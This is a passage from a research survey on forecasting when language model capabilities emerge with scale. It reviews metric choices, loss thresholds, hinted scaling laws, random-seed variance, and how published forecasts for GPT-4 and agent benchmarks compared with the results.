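Other jumps remain even under finer metrics. Berti and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues found sharp rises on several tasks even when answers could earn partial credit, including a periodic table task and French-to-English translation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found that jumps on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, persisted under two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the right option.

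Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the metric argument had fully refuted the idea of emergence. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews this literature and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. The evidence supports that conclusion. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump, and probably did so for GPT-3's arithmetic, but it can't explain a jump in a model's underlying probabilities.

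### Thresholds in the training loss

Du's group tracked training loss instead of model size to find the point at which an ability appears. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks at many points during training. On four tasks (MMLU, C-Eval, the GSM8K math word problems and a Chinese version of GSM8K), scores stayed near chance and began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain value. Models with the same loss tended to perform similarly even if their sizes differed.

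This could help a forecaster, because loss is much easier to predict than a task score. If a small model starts to score above chance at a particular loss after very long training, the developer can estimate when a larger model will reach the same loss. But someone must first train a model past the threshold to locate it. Du's group located the thresholds from scores that had already risen, so the method can't predict when models will begin to succeed at a task that every model still fails.

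The threshold may also move when the training text changes. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had equal capabilities across sizes and architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on tasks after a shift in the data.

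The mixture of training text can strongly affect what a model learns, as shown in an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), also described in the survey. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web pages. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, the model memorized almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. The change was sharp even when they measured it by loss on held-out text, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

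A developer can follow the loss throughout training. An outside evaluator would need the model's probabilities on a suitable text and enough information about the training data to know whether an earlier threshold still applies.

### The wrong options in multiple-choice tests

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when a model's probabilities improve steadily. An answer counts as right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, so the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

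| | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | Right |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 33% | Wrong |

The probabilities are small because the text could also continue in many other ways. The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option has risen even higher. A forecaster who predicted the correct option's probability perfectly would still have failed to predict the wrong answer.

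The researchers measured the effect on 12 benchmarks with five model families, including checkpoints saved at different points in training. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' results correlated with training compute, first using the log probability of the correct option and then using later steps in calculating the score.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first stage. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Some of that last drop is unavoidable, since a zero or one contains less information than a probability.

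The Brier score has the same problem, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. It made LaMDA's curves look smooth in the 2023 paper, but the later experiments show that individual questions can still be hard to predict with it.

One possible remedy is to fit a separate curve for every option on every question. Wrong options usually gain probability along with the correct one as compute increases, which suggests that such curves might exist. But the probabilities of the wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct option is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues left the forecasting to future work, so their study doesn't show how much the remedy would help. Fitting the curves would require the models' probabilities for every option, preferably at many points in training.

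### Repeated sampling and fine-tuning

Another approach is to give weak models more chances to succeed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) explains PassUntil, a method by Shengding Hu and colleagues that samples answers to each problem until the model gets one right. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem needs 10,000 attempts on average, so the number of attempts gives an estimate of its success rate. A forecaster can then fit a curve to these tiny rates instead of to scores of zero.

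Anyone who can run the model and mark its answers automatically can use repeated sampling, even without access to the model's probabilities. The difficulty is the number of answers needed. To rank weak models on AIME, van Adrichem and colleagues collected 4,096 answers to each of 60 problems. Llama 2 13B got about 145 of its 245,760 answers right, or 0.059%.

Success after many attempts can also be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time, more often than Llama 2 13B is. A forecaster who treats every success as a sign of mathematical ability could be extrapolating from lucky guesses.

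Rankings of weak models can depend on how an evaluator scores repeated attempts. Researchers compared average accuracy with the share of problems that a model solves at least once in several attempts. On AIME, the two measures ranked seven weak models in the same order for up to 50 attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the rank correlation between the measures was 0.62 with five attempts and 0.05 with 50.

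In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned weak models on the task. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Snell's team fine-tuned a model family on varying amounts of task data and fitted a law with the amount of data as a variable.

Fine-tuning smaller models could help predict the size at which an ability emerges. Suppose that models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters start to improve on a task after fine-tuning on 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 examples. The trend suggests that a model with about 30 billion parameters would need no fine-tuning. The forecast works only if fine-tuning shifts the threshold in a regular way as models grow. It also requires training the models, so an outside evaluator could use it only on models with public weights or through a developer's fine-tuning service.

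### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat score may also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024) studied opposing trends on easy and hard questions, and Berti and colleagues describe how such trends can make performance seem to stagnate. The invented scores below are for a four-option multiple-choice test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
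|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 40% | 35% | 75% |
| Hard | 30% | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

The overall score stays at 30% for three models and then doubles, but the separate scores change throughout. Scores on the hard questions first fall, perhaps because the models have learned enough to choose a tempting wrong answer, and then recover.

Splitting the questions by difficulty requires no access to the model beyond its individual answers. But a forecaster needs a reliable way to tell easy questions from hard ones, and must still predict when the trends will change direction. In the invented example, performance on the easy questions got worse just before the jump, so extending the latest trend would have predicted a further decline.

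### Reading an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to measure models without having them generate an answer. They run a written solution through a model and record, at every token, which tokens the model predicted were likely to come next.

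They calculate ten measures at each position, such as how uncertain the model was and whether the expert's token was among its top five guesses. They then average each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, which produces 80 proxy metrics:

proxy = Σ(weight × measure) / Σ(weight)

Suppose a solution has four tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's top five guesses include the first three but not the last. The top-five proxy is then (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2)/2.0, or 0.95. With equal weights it would be 0.75.

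In one experiment, the researchers ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Three other language models wrote the solutions. In each test, the predictor learned how to combine the proxies from the scores of 60% of the models on four benchmarks. It then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation with true scores |
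|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| One proxy | 0.54 |
| Three proxies combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 proxies combined | 0.81 |

The predictor's training data included no scores from the two withheld benchmarks, so this tests its predictions on new tasks. The data did include other benchmark scores for some of the ranked models, so not all of the models were new.

In a second experiment, researchers used tiny models, some with only 4 million parameters, to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a model with 1 billion parameters would perform after training on each. The best proxy ordered more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

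But the 85% figure is for the best of 80 proxies, apparently chosen after comparing them on the same 25 collections. A developer would have to choose a proxy in advance. The choice isn't obvious, because the best proxy here gave more weight to common tokens, while the one chosen most often for ranking reasoning models gave more weight to rare tokens.

In the third experiment, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the results of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, up to training step 80,000. They used the curves to estimate its scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The table gives the error in points for the average of all ten benchmarks and for five of them.

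| Benchmark | Proxy | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxy had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable on the other five, which is fair for three of them but not for ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA. Each error is based on one model's final score, so some of the very small errors may be due to luck.

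This experiment also fits accuracy as a function of the proxy, so someone forecasting mid-run would first have to predict the proxy's final value. The researchers tested that step separately on the six difficult benchmarks, predicting the proxy over about four times as much training. The error averaged 3% of the range over which the proxy had moved.

They forecast accuracy only on ten easier multiple-choice tests, not on those difficult benchmarks. The forecasts show that proxies can be more informative than loss, but they don't show that proxies can predict when a model will start to score above chance.

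The method needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which companies rarely provide for closed models. The solutions can come from people or from closed models, because the method uses only the solutions' text. All three experiments predicted results that already existed.

### Giving the model part of the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test itself easier. They give weak models part of a correct solution, measure how the score rises with the amount of help, and use that relationship to estimate how a stronger model would do without help. Their hints take three forms:

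- Truncation shows the model the first part of a solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden.
- Logit mixing combines the model's preferences for each next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model.

The first two leave out the final answer, so the model can't simply copy it. All three have a hint level, *H*, which is zero on the original test. The researchers fit a single law to every combination of model and hint level:

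score = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) · σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

Here *C* is the logarithm of compute or model size, and σ is the same S-curve as in earlier extrapolations. *L* and *A* are the curve's lower and upper limits, and *F* is a floor for models that have not yet begun to improve. The law assumes that extra help and extra scale can substitute for each other at a fixed rate.

In this invented example, the floor and lower limit are 0 and the upper limit is 1.

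| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Three quarters of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 0.2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 1.8% | 50% | 88% |
| 10²³ | ? | | |

Scores without hints are too low to measure well. When the model gets hints, another quarter of the solution helps as much as ten times the compute. Each adds 2 to the input of the S-curve. At 10²⁰ operations, the model with half the solution is at −2 (12%), so without the hint it would be at −6. A model with 1,000 times the compute gains 6, which puts it at 0, or 50%, without a hint.

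### Accuracy of hinted forecasts

The clearest test used Delphi, a series of openly available models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Without hints, their GSM8K scores stayed near zero up to about 10²² training operations, but the model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%. Logit mixing predicted that score to within 3 points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. An S-curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

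They repeated the logit-mixing forecast with nine sets of small models. The error averaged 3.3 points and never exceeded 6.6, even when the largest model in the set used only 0.03% of the target model's compute.

Another forecast of Delphi's scores used its loss on the written solutions. With data from only the small models, the forecast was almost zero and was off by 16 to 24 points, because there were still no successes to show how loss relates to accuracy. Adding results from 11 stronger models fixed the loss-to-accuracy curve, but small errors in the predicted loss then produced large errors in the predicted score. The same sensitivity makes it hard to convert per-token accuracy into exact-match scores.

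For the other families (versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma), the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. In 17 of 19 comparisons, counting those on Delphi, the average predicted the largest model's score better than an ordinary S-curve. Across all the families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the S-curve. Fitted to only two small Qwen2.5 models, the S-curve predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

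Hints also reduce the number of answers needed to rank existing weak models. With truncation, one hinted answer per problem ranked seven models about as well as five ordinary answers on AIME and six on HLE. Ranking the models by their loss on the reference solutions worked less well on AIME and slightly worse than chance on HLE. That result is a reason not to rely on a single simple proxy, though it doesn't test the combinations that Patel and colleagues used.

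### Where hints fail

A hint is useful only if it separates weak models that would otherwise have the same score. The researchers demonstrated this with a deliberately useless hint, which replaces the model's answer with the correct one in a fraction *H* of cases. The score becomes:

*H* + (1 − *H*) × score without hints

Hints can distinguish between models that score zero without them only if they leave some of the work to the model, but not so much that every weak model still fails. Otherwise, these models get the same score at every hint level, however different their abilities are.

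Truncation didn't always achieve this. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when given the entire solution except the answer. When masking and truncation were used separately, forecasts far ahead on Delphi had large errors in opposite directions. Averaging the two forecasts worked well partly because these errors cancelled out, which may not happen on another task.

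Logit mixing was more accurate on Delphi, but its accuracy depended on having several training runs at most levels of compute. With only the original run at each level, its average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Logit mixing also failed on Qwen2.5, with a teacher from the same family. At intermediate hint levels, the smaller models unexpectedly outscored the larger ones. The smaller models' next-token probabilities were more evenly spread, so the teacher's logits had more influence on their output. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly restored the expected order and reduced the forecast's error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

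The 17 successes out of 19 are also weak evidence about how often the method raises false alarms. For the main comparison, the researchers excluded families in which every model scored zero without hints, because they considered those forecasts trivial. But the method could wrongly predict a jump in those families. A safety team would need to know how often that happens, which the main results don't measure.

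The researchers withheld the stronger models' scores when fitting each forecast, but they had chosen the law's general shape after examining curves that included those models. A forecaster working before the next model exists can't examine curves that include it.

Truncation and masking work on closed models because the only access they need is the ability to prompt the model. Logit mixing needs the model's logits at every token and a stronger teacher model with the same tokenizer. All three methods also need correct written solutions. The solutions for AIME and HLE came from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so other models could already solve those problems. For an ability that no model has yet, people would have to write the solutions.

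## Abilities that emerge in some training runs and not in others

Training starts from random initial weights and goes through the text in a random order, and both depend on a number called the random seed. All the forecasts described above leave out the seed and assume that a model's size, training text and recipe determine its score. If two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different abilities, part of the error in any forecast is due to chance, and collecting more past scores could not remove it.

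### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training the same models many times. On several tasks, the scores of identical models fell into two groups, one high and one low, with few in between.

| Task | Models | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on at most 35 digits | 1 to 12 layers | 200 |
| Counting over sequences twice as long as in training | 1 to 8 layers | 250 |
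| Turning statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80, or 20 in some tests of the larger model |

In the question task, a model reads "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" and has to produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training examples fit two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb or moving the first one, and only the test sentences distinguish between the rules. Three-layer models scored around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to move the first auxiliary verb.

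Because training Qwen2.5 from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, the researchers reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. A score near 0% is far below chance and means the model didn't give a valid answer letter, so the jump mostly comes from learning the test's format. The larger model's runs all scored around chance or better on the same mixture.

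On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size. The share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually, except from two layers to three, where successes first appeared. There seems to be a minimum size below which no seed works, but many runs above it still fail, so someone who trains one model per size will often place the threshold too high.

A change in the share of runs that succeed can also hide progress. On the counting task, the successful runs improved steadily as the models got wider, but average accuracy fell because fewer runs succeeded, and then recovered.

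The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. But earlier work had already found large differences between seeds on similar length and grammar tasks, and resetting two layers of Qwen2.5 is not the same as training it again. The experiments show that chance can produce sudden jumps, but they don't measure how many of the 67 emergent tasks in BIG-bench jump because of it.

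### The error that remains when the odds are known

In a hypothetical example, a successful training run scores 80% on a task and a failed run scores 0%. The chance of success rises smoothly with model size, and three developers each train one model at every size.

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Lowest possible RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
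| 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 56 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 37 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 72 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 24 |

Developer A would report that the ability emerges at size 3 and Developer B that it emerges at size 5, while Developer C would see it appear, disappear and reappear as its models get larger. If the runs are independent, the score jumps once and never falls in about 57% of such series, and it falls at least once in 41%.

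If a predictor is given the exact chance of success, *p*, its best prediction by squared error is again the average, here 80*p*, which gives an RMSE of 80 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Across the five sizes, the RMSE is 33 points and the R² is 0.32, and more records can't improve either figure.

Predicting the more likely outcome at each model size would be right for 74% of runs and off by 80 points for the rest. Zhao and colleagues recommend separately forecasting the odds that a run succeeds and the score it would get if it did.

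This uncertainty ends with training, after which a few test questions will show which group the model is in. On BIG-bench's random split, the neighbouring results usually revealed the outcome. They couldn't for the withheld PaLM model, but better settings alone halved the predictor's squared error there, so luck in PaLM's training probably wasn't the main cause of that half of the error. Nobody can tell how much of the remaining error was due to luck, because the archive has only one run of PaLM at each size.

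### Learning where to look in the text

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces several sudden gains in ability to changes in attention, which may help explain why an ability emerges in one training run and not in another. An attention head is a component of the model that determines, for each token, how much information the model draws from each earlier token. Its pattern is sparse if only a few of those earlier tokens matter.

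The text "1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8" should continue with 9. One attention head can attend to the token just before each position, so that the position of the 9 also stores that an 8 came before it. Another head can then attend from the final 8 to that position and copy the 9. The model needs both heads, and each has to give most of its attention weight to one token out of many.

The researchers used ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most of these runs come from a set that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released with *PolyPythias* to show how much training depends on the random seed. The tasks included repeating a sequence, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

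The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in runs of the same size, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the sequence, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a true rate of 74% would still produce ten successes out of ten about 5% of the time.

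To test whether attention caused the jump, the researchers copied attention patterns from the model saved just after it into the model saved just before. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed, except attention to the right tokens. The researchers had picked those 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery looks somewhat better than it would with heads picked in advance.

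Artificial tasks gave a cleaner test. In one, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and the model had to learn which 3. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right bits for another output. When the researchers nudged every head towards the right bits, the model learned the task almost at once. Longer inputs made the search much harder, and extra heads made it faster. The researchers suspect that each head searches separately, so more heads give more chances to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often.

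The evidence covers elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the main experiments use a single prompt for each task. Scores on other prompts for the same task jumped at different points in training, so a score averaged over many questions could rise more gradually. Nobody has yet shown that an ability such as solving word problems also emerges only after a few attention patterns form.

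### Forecasts from an earlier internal change

If an ability depends on several parts, the appearance of one part may signal that the ability will follow. Gunner Levi Howe tests this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint. The ability is again copying from earlier in the text, and the warning sign is the appearance of an attention head that attends to the previous token.

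Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with different seeds on an artificial language in which phrases sometimes repeat. All 30 learned to copy, the earliest at step 5,650 and the latest at step 7,400. An alarm went off when the previous-token head passed a fixed level, typically 975 steps before copying appeared. The alarms went off in nearly the same order as the models learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977).

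A measure can correlate with arrival time and still give little warning. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it went off only about 50 steps before arrival, when the change was already under way. Forecast ranges based on the head's progress were 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the 1,750-step spread in arrival times, and they contained the arrival time in all 15 runs held back for testing.

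Howe then committed to the rule before training new models. It was right for all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on another artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, more than doubled the gap between alarm and arrival. So did halving the batch, the amount of text in each update. In 80 runs under various settings, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to arrival, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of arrival at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The new rule was right for all five runs in a further test.

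The false-alarm test is the most informative part. Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, where copying would not help, and the alarm never went off. Howe then designed a language, also without repetition, in which attending to the previous token was useful for something other than copying. The alarm went off in all ten runs. Requiring a slight improvement in copying as well as the change in the head brought the false alarms back to zero. Ten runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

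The only models that failed to learn copying in these tests were those deliberately made unable to learn it. The experiment therefore shows how well the signal predicts when an ability will emerge, but not how well it predicts whether an ordinary run will fail to develop the ability by chance, which was the larger source of uncertainty for Zhao and colleagues. The method also requires a known precursor. Researchers had already worked out how copying develops, but Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. The method also requires measuring the model's attention throughout training, which usually only its developer can do.

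### Larger models and ordinary benchmarks

Developers seldom train a frontier model twice, so the evidence about random seeds comes from smaller models. This evidence is fairly reassuring for ordinary benchmarks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The last column gives the standard deviation between runs, averaged over training.

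| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.2 |

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Differences this small hardly matter to a predictor with an error of 5 points. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found larger swings of 2 to 4 points at 1.3 billion parameters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests using the variation among the last saved copies of a model as a lower limit on the error of any forecast of its score. That limit does not include differences between separate training runs.

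But these results leave the question open for emergent abilities. In the MMLU row, the ten models still scored at chance after training on 210 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on a continuous measure as well as in accuracy. They trained that model only once, and the repeated runs all stopped before that point, so they can't show whether the timing of the jump depends on the seed.

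Models with similar average accuracy can also differ in how they answer individual questions. In the repeated Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found similar accuracy for every seed except two at 410 million parameters, whose loss had spiked during training. But agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. If the models chose each of four options equally often, two seeds with that level of agreement would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions.

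Large models may vary less between training runs than small ones do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried many random combinations of training settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They also assume that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, which would leave little room for luck. Zhao and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with that assumption if it is applied strictly, because the training loss of their Qwen2.5 runs formed a single smooth group while the MMLU results split. The assumption could still hold far from a threshold, where nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail. A larger model will be past the threshold for many tasks that small models learn only by luck, but it may be close to the threshold for the harder tasks that a forecaster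 would be asked about.

### What one run per size hides

Most archives contain only one trained model at each size. A low score could mean that the model is too small or that this particular run failed, and the records look the same in both cases. The two BIG-G versions in BIG-bench don't count as a repeat, because they come from the same training runs. Different model families provide separate runs, but they also differ in data and design. Even if those differences didn't matter, six families with one run each would give only a rough estimate of the chance that a run succeeds. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error is about 20 percentage points.

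A developer can train several copies of a small model and estimate how the odds of acquiring an ability change with size, provided that some of the copies acquire it. If none do, the developer can't tell from those runs whether the ability will never appear or would appear in a slightly larger model. Howe recommends repeating training in a different way, by deliberately training models that can't acquire an ability, so that developers can measure how often a warning is false before relying on it.

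The order in which abilities appear may carry over between models better than the timing does. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and they usually learned tasks that combine two skills after the separate skills. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since the tasks range from very easy to fairly hard. The order was less consistent when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

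Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training, without using the model's scores on that task over time. They compared the model's internal activity on the task with its activity on other tasks whose accuracy curves they knew. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. However, they calculated that activity only from prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method can't predict the curve while the model still fails every question.

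## Forecasts checked against later models

Most of the predictors described so far estimated scores that already existed, so researchers could look at those scores when choosing a formula or a cut-off. Even Ruan and colleagues, who published their curves before checking them on newer models, needed those models' scores on standard benchmarks. Someone who publishes a forecast before the model exists has neither set of scores. They have to estimate both how fast models will improve in general and how much that improvement will raise the score on a particular test.

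### GPT-4's coding score

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used much smaller models trained in similar ways to make two forecasts about it. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast of GPT-4's loss on the company's own code was very accurate, although it was based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, the coding test. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

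−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. In an invented example, k is 0.2 and the left side is 2.0 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 14%. With 1,000 times the compute, the left side falls to 0.5 and the typical pass rate rises to about 60%.

The formula works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems, presumably for this reason, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

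The omitted problems are the ones on which GPT-4 could have shown a new ability. The formula also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rates, which doesn't determine the benchmark score. Pass rates of 30% and 30% on two problems have the same average logarithm as 90% and 10%, but the scores are 30% and 50%. OpenAI published its forecast together with the result and graphed only one of the six groups, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the other five.

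### A task that reversed direction

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. It can happen when a wrong answer is the more likely continuation of the text. One such task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. For example, a player might have a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $20, take the bet and win. The bet loses $7 on average, so the right answer is no, even though the player won. The worked examples in the prompt have correct answers but are misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad one loses.

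*Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces results in which scores started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² training operations. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. It also noted that another group had recently found a similar reversal, which would have given a forecaster who knew of it some reason to distrust the falling curve.

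### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published forecasts that anyone can now check. They wanted to predict the best score that any model would have reached by a given date. Most leading developers no longer disclose training compute, so the method starts from the calendar:

- z = c · date + d
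- score = σ(e · z + f)

Here z measures general ability, and σ is the same S-curve as before. For z, the researchers used chess-style ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They fitted the straight line only to models that outscored every earlier model, and the S-curve to all models.

Suppose the best rating today is 1,300, it is expected to rise by 100 points a year, and a benchmark's estimated S-curve is σ(0.01z − 13.5), where z is the rating. The best score today is then 38%, and the forecast for next year is 62%. If the rating actually rises by 150 points, the score will be 73%, and the forecaster has misjudged the pace of general progress. If the rating rises as expected but the true curve is twice as steep and still passes through today's score, next year's score will be 82%, and the forecaster has misjudged how scores on this benchmark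 change with rating.

Pimpale and colleagues first back-tested six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks, predicting later models from earlier ones. Predicting a model's rating from its release date, and then its score from that rating, gave an RMSE of 9.5 points for the leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Replacing the ratings with the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points. They chose the ratings anyway, because almost every leading model has one, while many lack some of the benchmark scores. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and none of the six benchmarks requires a long series of actions, so the back-test gave little evidence about the forecasts that followed.

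### The forecasts for January 2026

Those forecasts cover three tests of agents, which are models that work on a computer over many steps.

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python software projects. The model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes.
- Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 0 is the performance of the starting code, and 1 is the level of human experts.

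An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and for the best public results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. The 59.9% in the table comes from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

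| Test and scaffold | Forecast | Actual | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best public | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | At least 59.9% | Probably too low |
| Cybench, best public | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | No comparable score | Ungraded |
| RE-Bench, simple | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The error was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, and larger on Cybench, than the typical error in the back-test. It is uncertain how accurate the forecast for the simple scaffold was. GPT-5 Mini, a small version of a model from August 2025, scored 59.9% on a leaderboard where models get only a command line, and larger models would presumably do better. But GPT-5 Mini reasons at length before it answers, which the forecast didn't account for.

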